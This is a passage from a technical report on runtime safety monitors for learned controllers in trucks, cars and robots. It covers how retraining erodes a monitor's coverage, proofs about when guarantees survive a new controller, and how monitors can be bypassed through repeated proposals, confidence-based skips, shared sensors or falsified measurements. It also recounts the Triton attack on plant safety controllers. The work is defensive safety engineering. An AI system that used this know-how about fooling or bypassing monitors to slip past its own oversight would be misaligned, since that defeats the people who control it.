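| Vehicles doubled | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Both doubled | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |

Without the monitor, the fifth version was the safest at every traffic level, but with the monitor the second version was the safest. With twice as many vehicles, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when it drove alone and 18% more often when the monitor was on. Training still improved safety overall, because the first version with the monitor crashed more often than the fifth at every level.

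Averaged over the four traffic levels, the fifth version of the controller with its monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre. Terrosi and colleagues calculate that reusing the monitor's coverage measured with the second version would have given an estimate of 0.107, which is 39% too low.

Coverage fell partly because training removed easy cases, but also because the crashes that the monitor missed became more frequent. With the number of vehicles doubled, the crashes it prevented fell from 0.52 to 0.31 per kilometre, while those it missed rose from 0.17 to 0.20. Part of the rise may come from the set-up. A better driver travels further before its first crash, so the fifth version probably reached streets and junctions that the second rarely did.

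Chance may also explain part of the rise. Each version had 600 runs at each traffic level, so at most 600 crashes. By a rough calculation, the drop in coverage is far too large to be random, but the 18% rise in crashes could be, and the 4% rise in default traffic is little evidence of a real change. The evidence for a real rise is stronger across all four levels combined, where the fifth version crashed 13% more often than the second with the monitor on. But both versions are snapshots from a single training run, and another might have gone differently.

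Terrosi and colleagues chose an immature driver because it crashed often enough to count, and even the last version was far more dangerous than any real product. They do not expect the numbers to carry over to real cars, and they say that the experiment does not show how common such surprises are. It does show that anyone making a safety argument cannot simply assume they won't happen. The replay method also meant that the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause one, for instance by braking hard in front of another car, and they did not consider how severe the crashes were.

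They proposed repeating the study with better-trained drivers and several courses of training. No direct replication seems to have appeared since.

### Updates that keep earlier successes

Related work suggests that real retraining often breaks Popov and Strigini's condition for a safe change. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes a controller that steers an aircraft along a runway using camera images. Its developers retrained it on situations where it was known to fail. The new version failed much less often on the runway that supplied the training data. On a runway in Atlanta, it did better than the old version from some starting states but worse from others. If a monitor were weak in those other states, the update could raise the accident rate.

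Some developers try to build the condition into the update itself. *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (2026) leaves the original network unchanged and adds recovery skills to it. Each update must correct measured failures while the controller continues to succeed under the conditions listed in a memory of earlier successes. This comes close to what Popov and Strigini ask for, but it protects performance only under the conditions in the memory. A truck that still passes 10,000 recorded encounters may fail in an unrecorded one because of an error the update introduced.

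*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) avoids coverage by giving the driving policy and its safety monitor one combined failure rate in a model of accidents at junctions. This removes the risk of multiplying mismatched figures. But the builder has to measure the combined rate again for each new version, and using separate figures was supposed to avoid that expensive test.

### When a guarantee survives a new controller

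Runtime assurance is meant to let engineers replace the learned controller without repeating the safety argument for the monitor. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is possible. The paper is a draft dated September 2026 and has not been peer reviewed, but its main proofs are short enough to check by hand.

They state three conditions:

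- In every cycle, the monitor computes a set of permitted actions. The whole set must be free of unrecoverable actions, except with a small known probability.
- Only permitted actions reach the motors. If the controller proposes anything else, the fallback takes over, and the controller has no way around the monitor.
- A safety argument made at design time shows that permitted actions and the fallback together keep the machine safe, again with a small remaining risk.

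Suppose the loaded truck will be about 2.1 metres from a pallet at the end of the cycle, and the scanner's error is at most 10 centimetres. As before, the truck brakes at 1 metre per second squared after 0.3 seconds. It could stop from any speed up to 1.82 metres per second if the true distance were 2.2 metres, but only up to 1.72 if it were 2.0 metres. The monitor therefore permits speeds up to 1.72 metres per second, because these are recoverable at every distance within the scanner's error.

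The worst possible controller has access to the true distance and the permitted set, and always selects the most dangerous action in that set. Even this controller can do harm only if the set contains an unrecoverable action. Wan and colleagues prove that the highest probability with which any controller can take an unrecoverable action equals the probability that the set contains one. This limit holds whether the network is ordinary, retrained or sabotaged.

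This is an exact condition for keeping unrecoverable actions away from the motors, but it is not necessary for avoiding accidents. A truck that drives too fast towards a pallet may still avoid a collision if somebody moves the pallet.

The ban on bypasses is easy to break by accident. A designer who wants fewer spurious trips might let the monitor skip its check whenever the network reports high confidence. Wan and colleagues point out that a network that always reports high confidence could then do anything unchecked. On Nesti and colleagues' rover, only the safe domain can drive the motors, so the network cannot bypass it. The theorem also assumes a single monitor between the controller and the motors. If the truck had one monitor for speed and another for its lifting fork, the analysis would have to be redone for the pair.

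### Repeated attempts

Many monitors test each proposed action separately rather than computing a safe set. They may use a learned classifier or a few random simulations, for example, and the designers measure how often a dangerous action passes. That rate is valid for one proposal per decision, but some controllers can make several. Synergistic Simplex requests a new proposal after a rejection, and many planners generate a list of candidates and carry out the first that passes.

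Suppose a check lets through 5% of dangerous routes, and the learned driver proposes ten dangerous routes in turn. If the check's errors are independent, the probability that at least one route passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40.

With fifty routes it is 0.92. Repeated attempts are enough, even if the network is not malicious and has no information about the check.

The inflation depends on how the errors are related. The figure would stay at 5% if the check made the same mistake about all ten routes or about none of them, and would reach 50%, the worst case for ten attempts, if it never made two mistakes at once. A builder who does not know this has to assume the worst case, limit the number of attempts, or compute a permitted set. With the truck's limit of 1.72 metres per second, for example, the monitor would reject every higher speed, however many the network proposed.

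Retraining can therefore weaken this kind of monitor even if the new network makes no new kinds of error. If the old version proposed one route per decision and the new one proposes ten, the measured 5% no longer applies.

### The risk per decision

Wan and colleagues add up the risk over time. If the permitted set contains an unrecoverable action with probability at most *α* in each cycle, and *η* is the risk that remains in the design-time argument, the probability of an accident during *N* cycles is at most

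*Nα* + *η*.

A truck that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. To meet a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, *α* can be at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹² even if *η* is zero. That is one bad set in 360 billion decisions, or in about 1,140 years of driving, which is too rare to confirm by testing decisions one at a time.

The number is so small because the bound treats every decision as a demand. It allows for a controller that attempts the worst action 36,000 times an hour, but the truck's learned driver causes one demand in 100 hours. The bound is also pessimistic because it counts each cycle as a separate chance of an accident, although a scanner that misjudges a distance will probably do so for many cycles in a row.

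Designers can avoid most of the sum by making the check deterministic. A fixed formula sets the truck's speed limit from the range of possible distances, so the only randomness is in the scanner's reading. If the true distance has probability *Γ* of falling outside the estimated range at any point in the hour, the accident probability for that hour is at most *Γ* + *η*. The target of 10⁻⁷ then applies once to the whole hour. The target is still demanding, but the designers can concentrate on how well the machine estimates its position and surroundings.

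*Γ* has to be calculated for all the measured quantities together. Wan and colleagues give the example of 13 quantities, each with its own 95% confidence interval. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 13 true values lie inside their intervals is only 51%.

### What the monitor cannot observe

Sometimes no check can be both safe and useful, because the monitor cannot distinguish a dangerous situation from a harmless one. Suppose the truck is moving at 2 metres per second, 2.2 metres from a pallet. On a dry floor it needs 1.93 metres to stop, so it may continue for the moment. On a damp floor with a heavy load it needs 2.6 metres, so it must not continue. If the monitor's sensors give the same readings in both cases, the monitor will permit the speed equally often in both.

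Wan and colleagues put this as an inequality:

*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1.

On the truck, *α* is the probability that the monitor permits a dangerous speed on the damp floor, and *β* is the probability that it blocks a harmless one on the dry floor. The third term, *δ*, is the total variation distance between the distributions of sensor readings on the two floors. If the distributions are identical, *δ* is 0, and a monitor that permits the speed on 99% of dry floors also permits it on 99% of damp ones.

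A moisture sensor would help only as far as it separates the two cases. If it raised *δ* to 0.9, *α* and *β* would still add up to at least 0.1. A builder who wanted *α* to be one in a million would have to accept refusals on about one dry floor in ten. Better software would not change this, because the limit comes from the information in the readings.

The truck can still operate safely if the operator keeps it off damp floors, or if the monitor permits only speeds that are safe whether or not the floor is damp and hands over to the fallback when no such speed exists. These measures reduce the truck's performance or restrict where it works, and the builder has to choose among them before the truck enters service.

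### Error bounds that belong to one controller

The guarantee for a new controller also requires *Γ* to hold whatever the controller does. Builders often estimate such bounds from recorded drives, but the old controller determined where those drives went. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly bounds estimated this way can fail.

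In their example, a machine has a single state *x*, which must not fall below zero. The engineers' model assumes that a positive command increases *x*, but on the real machine it reduces *x*. During the recorded runs, the old controller always gave the same small negative command, so *x* rose and every run was safe. The engineers use conformal prediction to find an error bound that covers 90% of these runs, then build a safety filter that keeps a margin of that size.

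The filter gives a large positive command to maintain the margin. This drives *x* down, and every run becomes unsafe within the example's 2 seconds. The bound was correct for the old controller, but the new commands caused larger model errors than any in the recordings. A model with its sign reversed is an extreme case that a single test drive would expose. Smaller errors of the same type could go unnoticed, for instance if no one had recorded how a truck's brakes behave at the speeds a new version tends to drive.

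Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues repair the method by enlarging the margin before each update. The new margin must be at least the error measured under the current controller plus the largest increase the update could cause. Suppose the current margin is 1.0, the measured error is 1.1, and each unit of change in the margin could raise the error by up to 0.2. A new margin of 1.125 is enough, because increasing the margin by 0.125 could raise the error by at most 0.025, from 1.1 to 1.125. After the update, the engineers collect new data and repeat the calculation.

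This method works for gradual changes, but the margin can become too large to be useful. The constant that links a change in commands to a change in error grows exponentially with the length of the run. The method also updates a filter with a known structure, so a builder who retrained a whole network would first have to bound how much its commands could change in every state.

People may also adapt to a new version. If the truck starts to take corners faster, workers may step back earlier or stop using that aisle. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses the same problem, in which an update to the controller changes how its surroundings behave and invalidates a bound based on their earlier behaviour. Its method likewise adds an allowance for the planned update before transferring the guarantee.

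### Sound for every action or effective on average

The experiment by Terrosi and colleagues and the theorem by Wan and colleagues concern different kinds of monitor, so their results are compatible even though they seem to conflict. In the experiment, retraining the driver undermined an unchanged monitor, while the theorem allows any change to the controller.

The monitor in CARLA made every version of the driver safer, but it failed to prevent between 24% and 46% of the crashes, depending on what the driver tended to do wrong. Wan and colleagues require a check that is sound for every action, including dangerous actions that the current controller never proposes. If the monitor blocks all dangerous actions, it does not matter which of them a new version proposes.

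A builder who wants a coverage figure that stays valid after retraining could also claim only the coverage for the kind of hazard the monitor catches least often, provided the list of kinds is complete. In the truck example, the monitor caught 99% of one kind of hazard and 50% of the other, so its average coverage cannot fall below 50%, whatever the mix. Using 50% would predict at most 11 collisions from 22 demands, compared with the true 6.1. This estimate is imprecise but conservative, and the builder has to measure only the new demand rate.

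The distinction also affects how the network should be trained. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a network trained behind a safety filter, without taking the filter into account, can in the long run perform as well as one trained with the limits in mind. The proof assumes that the filter never lets the machine leave the safe set. The network may come to depend on the filter, as in Phan and colleagues' pendulum tests, but *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues that this is not a problem as long as the filter stays on after training. That is true of a sound filter, but if a monitor has 99% coverage, a network that places ten times as many demands of the same kinds on it will cause ten times as many accidents.

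Terrosi and colleagues ask whether using the monitor's alerts to train the network would reduce the monitor's coverage even further. This seems likely, since the network would learn to avoid the hazards that the monitor detects but not those it misses. The demand rate could then fall to almost zero while the accident rate hardly changed.

Even a sound check is partly affected, because it relies on sensors. The truck's permitted speeds are correct only if the scanner has detected the obstacle. If a retrained driver finds a shorter route past racks with overhanging loads, the scanner will miss more obstacles per hour, even though the monitor is unchanged. Wan and colleagues cover this case by requiring *Γ* to hold for every controller. In a warehouse, the builder must therefore calculate *Γ* for the worst route the truck could take, which may be much harder than calculating it for the truck's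 current routes.

### When the machine changes

The permitted set also depends on the machine's physical properties. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when these properties change but the monitor's model does not. In the simulation, a small vehicle had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. A shield changed the network's commands only as much as needed to keep the vehicle farther from each obstacle than its braking distance.

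The experiment used five versions of the network, all trained with one braking force and one mass, and then varied both. At a quarter of the original braking force, the vehicle needs four times the distance to stop, but the shield still used the original distance. Collisions occurred mainly with weak brakes and heavy vehicles. Once the shield had the correct values, there were no collisions in the tested range, even though the networks had not been retrained. This fits the theorem, because the safety came from the shield and not from the network's training.

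Further training after the shield's update made little difference in most configurations and helped mainly when the vehicle could accelerate harder than before. The shield's intervention rate was a poor guide to the network's quality, since lighter vehicles triggered more interventions but reached the goal about as often or more often. Stolz and colleagues warn that their vehicle is simple and expect larger effects in complex machines.

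Stolz and colleagues link the shield to the other engineering models, so that a new value for the braking force automatically updates the shield. This works when an engineer enters a design change into a model. But when a brake pad wears down on a real truck, somebody has to notice and measure the change before the models and the shield can reflect it.

### Reassessment after retraining

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that builders need to assess the controller and monitor together, in numbers, at every change to the learned part. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, similarly recommends release tests that exercise the updated policy with its monitor, filter and fallback under the changed conditions. For a monitor that is only effective on average, this is hard to avoid. For a sound one, much of the earlier evidence can stay in place:

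| Evidence | Does it survive retraining? |
|---|---|
| Hardware failure rate (PFH) | Yes, unless the new version causes so many more stops that contactors wear out faster |
| Proof of the takeover rule | Yes, if the machine, its top speed and the assumptions about its surroundings are unchanged |
| Demand rate | No. The builder has to measure it again, and a higher rate can move the function from the PFD scale to the PFH scale |
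| Measured coverage | No. It describes the monitor together with the old version |
| Threshold of a learned monitor | Only if the calibration did not depend on the old version's errors or internal values |

The last row covers many of the learned monitors described earlier. A failure predictor that reads a network's internal values may give meaningless scores after retraining, because the same values no longer represent the same things. Cao and colleagues note that their monitor depends on the policy and the barrier certificate together, so when they update the policy on a robot arm, they retrain both. The shutdown layer then changes whenever the controller does, and an assessor has to treat each release as a change to the safety function.

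The builder learns more from comparing the two versions case by case than from comparing their totals. On the truck, the drop from 100 demands to 22 suggests a large improvement, but running both versions on the same recorded encounters would show that the new one fails on at least two overhanging loads that the old one handled. Those new failures are the cases to replay with the monitor switched on, because only they can raise the accident rate if everything else stays the same. A comparison that finds no new failures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the recordings come from a route the old version chose.

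## Shared sensors, shared outputs and attacked measurements

A monitor can have its own processor, memory and power supply and still depend on the learned controller for information. Suppose workers step into the truck's path 5,000 times a year, and the learned driver and the monitor each overlook one worker in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both overlook the same worker once in a million encounters, or once in 200 years, which just meets the operator's target. If instead a tenth of the learned driver's misses come from dirt on a scanner that both use, both overlook about one worker in 10,000, and the truck hits somebody every two years.

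Shared preprocessing has the same effect and is harder to notice. A program might delete scanner readings that look like dust before sending the data to both computers. If it also deletes the faint reflections from a worker's dark trousers, neither computer can react to the worker, even though both are working correctly.

The monitor may also read the controller's output. Suppose the truck's monitor takes the speed from the learned driver, which reports 1 metre per second when the loaded truck is moving at 2. The monitor then acts when the pallet is 0.8 metres away instead of 2.6, and the truck hits the pallet at about 1.9 metres per second. Yang and Wang's pedestrian monitor had a similar weakness because it relied on the network's labels.

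Designers still want such links, because a monitor with less information has to be more cautious. Perception Simplex, the car design with a proved obstacle detector, has no information about lanes, so it brakes for some vehicles parked safely in the next lane.

### What Synergistic Simplex allows

Synergistic Simplex, published in May 2026, lets the safety layer use some outputs of the learned software. Bansal and colleagues believe that ISO 26262 and the aviation software standard DO-178C prohibit this, and they try to show when it does no harm.

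The argument uses a graph of how faults spread. Each node is a function in the driving software. An arrow from one node to another means the second function depends on the first, and a fault passes along the arrow with some probability. The graph has no loops, and every path ends at one final function, such as the planner. The learned obstacle detector and the safety layer's geometric one are separate nodes, and a missed obstacle reaches the planner only if both are faulty.

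Whether the safety layer may use another output depends on where that output sits in relation to the learned obstacle detector:

- **Independent outputs are allowed.** No path of arrows connects them to the learned obstacle detector in either direction. Bansal and colleagues place lane detection here.
- **Upstream outputs are prohibited.** They feed the learned obstacle detector, so one fault can corrupt both detectors. The program that cleans the truck's scanner data would be upstream.
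- **Downstream outputs are left open.** They depend on the learned obstacle detector. A link from them back to the safety layer would create a loop, which the model excludes, so Bansal and colleagues do not use them and leave the analysis to future work.

A simple calculation illustrates the case against having a safety detector rely on upstream outputs. Suppose a fault in the cleaning program has made the learned detector miss an obstacle. If nothing stops the miss, it reaches the planner with probability 0.9. The same fault corrupts the safety detector with probability 0.5, so the danger gets through in 45% of cases. In this model, a safety detector that did not depend on the cleaning program would stop every such miss.

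Caution about downstream outputs also seems right. If the detector misses an obstacle, a function that tidies up the list of detected obstacles receives no entry for it, so a safety layer that relies on the tidied list could miss it too.

For the independent case, let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane fault reaches the planner directly, *f*₂ the probability that an unprotected obstacle fault reaches it, and *f*₃ the probability that a lane fault corrupts the safety detector. If lane detection and learned obstacle detection both fail, the probability of a system failure under Synergistic Simplex is

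*f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃.

With illustrative values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the three designs compare as follows:

| What has failed | Learned software alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane detection only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Obstacle detection only | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

The formal guarantee is the zero in the second row, and the new link leaves it unchanged.

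### Whether lane detection is independent

That zero applies only when the learned obstacle detector fails and lane detection works. Bansal and colleagues assume correct lane detection in their tests and compare this assumption to the usual one that a car's brakes work. But the truck's brake has a PFH of 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is included in the chain's total, while a learned lane detector has no PFH to include. If a lane detection error can stop the safety layer from braking, the lane detector is part of the shutdown layer and needs a rating too.

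Bansal and colleagues' formula for a double failure suggests that faulty lane detection can create a failure mode that Perception Simplex doesn't have, although they also state that it creates none. Suppose the learned software misses a stationary car ahead and also places the lane boundary too far to one side. Perception Simplex brakes because it treats everything in view as being in the vehicle's path. Synergistic Simplex may decide that the stationary car is in the next lane, only release the throttle, and collide with it. Bansal and colleagues point out that the formal guarantee does not cover this double failure in either system.

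How much this matters depends on how often the two outputs fail together. The definition of independence rules out a path between lane detection and obstacle detection but allows a common ancestor that feeds both. In the test system, both outputs come from TransFuser++, a single end-to-end driving network, and use the same camera and LiDAR data. Bansal and colleagues assert that the outputs are independent in this network but report no test of this claim.

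If some layers of the network serve both outputs, a fault in those layers can corrupt both the obstacle and lane outputs. The fault then reaches the safety detector through the lane output. The rule against upstream outputs is meant to close this kind of route, which here has one extra step.

The effect on a rating could be large. In the example above, a lane fault raises the probability that a missed obstacle causes a failure by 0.36. If lane detection is wrong in 1 of every 1,000 cases where the network misses an obstacle, the added probability of failure per demand is 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, in the SIL 3 band. If shared layers make it wrong in one case in five, the added probability is 0.072, in the SIL 1 band. A builder could estimate the actual rate by collecting images in which the network misses obstacles and counting how often lane detection is also wrong.

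The LiDAR is another shared dependency, because the safety layer's detector also uses it. Bansal and colleagues assume that no sensor fails and leave sensor faults to other methods.

### Results in CARLA and nuPlan

The first tests used a parked vehicle on an otherwise empty road in the CARLA simulator, in daylight and clear weather. Bansal and colleagues recorded the network's commands without the parked vehicle and replayed them with it in place, so the car drove as if the network had not detected the vehicle. They ran each design 10 times with the vehicle in the car's lane and 10 times with it in the next lane.

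| Design | Own lane: runs with a collision | Next lane: routes completed | Mean time of completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

With the vehicle in the next lane, there were no collisions, and the lane information raised the number of completed routes from one to seven. A difference that large would arise by chance about once in 50 such experiments. Perception Simplex had already prevented every collision, so the gain was fewer spurious trips. The replayed commands did not affect the lane output, so the experiment could not show whether the obstacle and lane outputs fail together.

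The link in the other direction, which lets the safety layer request a new plan, requires a planner that accepts external limits. TransFuser++ does not, so Bansal and colleagues tested this link in a second simulator, nuPlan. The car got past the obstacle and finished its route in 29 of 39 runs (74%). It succeeded when the planner had begun to change lanes before the car entered the braking zone. No one has tested both links together in one car.

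A builder can use learned information with less risk by letting it only make the monitor stricter. The truck's scanner would still trigger a stop for anything within 2.5 metres, and a report from the learned driver could trigger a stop earlier but never cancel one. A wrong report would then cause a spurious trip instead of a missed hazard. This rule gives up the benefit that Synergistic Simplex was designed for, which is using lane information to let the car ignore some objects. To ignore pallets beside the aisle safely, the truck would need a lane signal with its own rating, for example from a magnetic strip in the floor.

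### Why an adversary has no failure rate

All these calculations give faults a probability or an average rate, which deliberate attacks don't have. Two scanners may each fail once in a thousand years and almost never on the same day, but someone with access to both can falsify their readings at the same time and choose to do it when a worker is in the aisle.

Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, works out when a monitor can withstand false measurements. The paper is an October 2026 preprint by a single author at the company NeuroBazar and has not been peer reviewed. It considers a mobile phone network in which a learned controller shifts load between radio cells. The monitor relies partly on reports from handsets, and an attacker may own some of them.

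The attacker in the proof controls up to *q* measurement channels, can make them report any value, and also influences the learned controller. When the other channels are exact, the monitor can keep the system safe without intervening needlessly only if the safety-relevant quantity can still be determined from the channels that remain after any 2*q* are removed.

On the truck, the safety-relevant quantity is the distance to the pallet. Suppose an attacker may control one distance sensor. If the truck has two sensors and they read 4.0 and 1.5 metres, the monitor cannot determine which reading is false. If a third sensor also reads 1.5 metres, the monitor can identify the 4.0 reading as false, because a pallet at 4.0 metres would mean that two readings were false. If every sensor measures the distance directly, the truck needs 2*q* + 1 sensors to tolerate attacks on *q* of them, so that one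 is left after 2*q* are removed.

The factor of two arises because the monitor must treat the correct readings as possibly false too. Suppose the attacker controls two of four sensors and sets both to 4.0 metres, while the other two correctly read 1.5. The monitor would receive the same readings if the pallet were 4.0 metres away and the attacker had falsified the other pair. As with the dry and damp floors, better software could not tell the two situations apart.

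However, the number of channels alone does not determine how many corrupted ones a system can tolerate. A truck with one scanner and four wheel-speed sensors has five channels, but it tolerates no corrupted channels because only the scanner can measure the distance to an unknown obstacle.

The condition applies only to the information the monitor needs, which is often less than the full system state. In Al-Eryani's simulated ring of six radio cells, the monitor tolerates one corrupted channel if it needs the load in every cell, two if it needs the load in only one cell, and three if it needs only the total load.

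### Safety at the price of needless stops

A monitor below this threshold can still be safe if it always assumes the worst. If the truck has two distance sensors and at most one is false, its monitor can use the shorter reading, which is never longer than the true distance. But the attacker can then stop the truck at any time by reporting a pallet that is not there. Al-Eryani proves more generally that a monitor does not miss a hazard if it considers every explanation consistent with its readings and acts on the most dangerous one. The condition on 2*q* channels determines whether the monitor can also leave the machine running when nothing is wrong.

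In a simulated attack, the load in a cell was supposed to stay within 1 unit of its target. A monitor that accepted whichever explanation of the measurements suited the attacker never intervened, and the load passed the limit at step 16 and later reached 52.9. A monitor that acted on the worst explanation handed over control at step 13, and the load peaked at 0.58. The attacker could still force the handover whenever it wanted by pushing the load towards the limit.

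This exchange may be acceptable for a truck, but it is dangerous where the fallback itself carries risk, as on an aircraft or a walking humanoid, because an attacker could trigger the fallback at will.

Ordinary measurement errors make the problem harder. If their combined size is at most *v*, the explanations that fit the readings can differ by up to

2*v*/*γ*,

where *γ* describes how clearly the channels that remain after removing any 2*q* show the safety-relevant quantity. A single direct distance reading has a *γ* of 1, so an error of up to 5 centimetres leaves 10 centimetres of doubt. If the remaining channels revealed the distance only faintly, with a *γ* of 0.05, the same error would leave 2 metres of doubt. The monitor would have to brake that much earlier.

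### Why trusted channels help

An attacker usually cannot reach every channel. In a mobile network, for example, the owner of a handset can falsify its reports but cannot write to counters inside the base station. If the channels the attacker cannot reach are enough to determine the safety-relevant quantity, the monitor can ignore all the others, however many of them are false.

With two trusted counters, Al-Eryani's network tolerates corruption of only one of its six handset channels, but adding a third counter lets it tolerate corruption of all six. Two adjacent counters did better than two on opposite sides of the ring, though Al-Eryani warns against generalizing from this because another network layout could reverse it.

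The original warehouse truck meets this threshold. Its safety controller needs only the scanner, so if the scanner has a private cable and nobody can change its settings remotely, an attacker could falsify every other measurement on the truck without affecting the controller. Adding a link from the learned driver, as in Synergistic Simplex, would remove part of that protection if the link could cancel a stop.

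At the other extreme, a monitor that reads only messages from the components it supervises has no trusted channel, so it cannot tolerate any corrupted ones. Al-Eryani built one that compared the reports of five software agents and lowered the trust score of any agent that disagreed with the rest. It quickly caught an agent that was wrong, cutting its score from 1.00 to 0.02. Under the constructed attack, however, the agents all reasoned correctly from false data and agreed with each other, and no score fell below 0.48 while the load left its safe range.

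An attacker can also create real hazards without falsifying measurements, for example by pushing pallets into the truck's path. A monitor whose sensors haven't been tampered with detects these hazards, but protection is then limited by what the fallback can handle. In Al-Eryani's simulation, the fallback handled up to two extra connections per period in one cell but not five.

The central condition is more credible than the simulation figures. It builds on an established result about recovering a system's state from corrupted sensors, and the proof that fewer channels are not enough is short. The figures come mostly from one small linear model. Part of the argument about delays is in a companion paper that was still in preparation. The proof assumes that the attacker keeps to the same channels throughout and knows the system's model exactly. When Al-Eryani gave the attacker a model with a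 1% error, the attack left detectable traces in 92% of trials.

Deriving the model from recorded data can overstate how many corrupted channels the system tolerates. When Al-Eryani fitted the network's model to its own data with an error of 0.14%, the calculated number of tolerable channels rose from one to three, although the real network still tolerated one. The number rose because the fitted model made some quantities look barely recoverable. A claim to tolerate *q* corrupted channels must therefore state the smallest accepted value of *γ*.

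### The Triton intrusion

Attackers have already reached a real shutdown system. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how intruders used malware called Triton in June and August 2017 against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These controllers, made by Schneider Electric, were meant to shut the plant down in an emergency, and the attack did not involve a learned controller.

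An indictment alleges that the intruders designed Triton to let the plant operate unsafely while appearing normal (US Department of Justice, *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*). Instead, the software caused a fault, and the safety controllers shut the plant down twice. The indictment names an employee of a Russian defence research institute, and its claims have not been proved in court.

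The FBI attributes the shutdown to errors in the intruders' software. The plant reached its safe state because the attack was faulty, and designers can't count on that. A working version would have removed the protection without any component failing, and PFD calculations don't account for this.

Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, report that the plant had not properly separated its safety system's network from other networks. The specialists who supported the safety system did not at first recognise the failures as an attack, and the plant called in security experts only after the failures recurred. A maintenance record may therefore list an attack as a faulty controller, which would distort failure data.

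The FBI recommends that operators keep safety systems on isolated networks, lock up the controllers, and display an alarm whenever a controller's key switch permits reprogramming. If other equipment needs data from the safety system, a one-way gateway should send it out and let nothing back in. With such a gateway on the truck, the safety controller could send the scanner's distances to the learned driver but receive nothing from it. In Synergistic Simplex, the gateway would let obstacle information reach the learned layer but block the lane information that the learned layer sends out.

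Jeffries and colleagues also recommend protection that does not depend on software, such as pressure relief valves and safety logic built from relays. A mechanical limit on the truck's top speed would offer similar protection. The limit could not prevent every collision, but nobody could raise it over a network.

### IEC 62443 and security levels

A separate series of standards, IEC 62443, covers the security of industrial control systems. Its security levels (SLs) have a similar name to SILs but grade protection against misuse and attack. SEW-Eurodrive's *Meaning of the security level* defines SL 1 as limiting use of the system to people with defined permissions, to protect against casual or accidental misuse. Higher levels, up to SL 4, protect against attackers with more skill and resources.

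Security levels apply to zones, which are groups of equipment with the same need for protection, and to conduits, which are the connections between zones. The documentation for PLCnext, an industrial control platform, describes a security level as a qualitative degree of confidence that a system is free of vulnerabilities and works as intended. The safety equipment maker Pilz lists seven groups of requirements for the levels: identification and authentication, control of use, system integrity, confidentiality of data, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and availability of resources.

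| | Safety integrity level | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| What it grades | A safety function, from sensor to actuator | A zone or conduit |
| What it protects against | Random hardware failures and design errors | Misuse and deliberate attack |
| Failure limit | A PFD or PFH | None |
| What can undermine it without any change to the equipment | More frequent demands | A newly discovered vulnerability |

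Medoff, of the certification company exida, argues that a claimed security level must also take into account how mature the manufacturer's development process is. Systematic capability must take this into account too.

There is no simple conversion between SILs and security levels. A scanner with a PFH in the SIL 3 band may accept new settings from anyone on the network, and a controller that is well protected against attack may have relays that weld shut. Some requirements overlap, and Braband (2016) compares them in *What's Security Level got to do with Safety Integrity Level?* to see which security levels a SIL can cover.

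*Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (Braband, 2017) aims to keep security and safety requirements, and their certification, as separate as possible. Security software may need an update within days of a new vulnerability, and separation lets the operator make that update without the new assessment that a change to rated safety software usually requires.

The separation is incomplete where a security device sits inside the safety chain. In a mailing-list exchange, an engineer asked whether a filter that passes only approved messages to a safety function would need the same level of assurance as the function itself. Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, agreed and called it "another can of worms". On the truck, a filter between the scanner and the safety controller could block a genuine warning, so it would have to meet SIL 2 like the rest of the chain. A filter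 on the learned driver's internet connection would not have to meet SIL 2, as long as the learned driver cannot affect the safety controller.

The connection that delivers new weights after every retraining gives an attacker a regular route into the truck. The builder can put the learned driver and the safety controller in separate zones, joined by a conduit that carries data only outwards from the safety controller. Corrupted weights can then increase the number of demands on the safety controller, but they can't reach it.

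## Testing and operating evidence for a numerical rating

The truck's target allows its monitor to miss at most one demand in 100,000. The hardware calculation and the proof of the takeover rule each cover part of the chain. Engineers can check the whole chain, including for errors nobody has thought of, by exposing it to many demands and counting the failures.

### The length of a failure-free test

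If the shutdown layer fails on a share *p* of all demands, it handles *n* independent demands without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. Testers who want 95% confidence choose *n* so that a system exactly at the permitted limit would get through only 5% of the time. This gives

*n* ≈ −ln(1 − confidence) / *p*.

The numerator is 3.0 for 95% confidence and 4.6 for 99%. If *p* is a failure rate per hour, *n* is a number of hours. The table uses the upper limit of each SIL band, which is the easiest value to show, and 95% confidence:

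| SIL | PFD to show | Failure-free demands | PFH to show | Failure-free hours | Years for one machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 |
| 3 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,200 |

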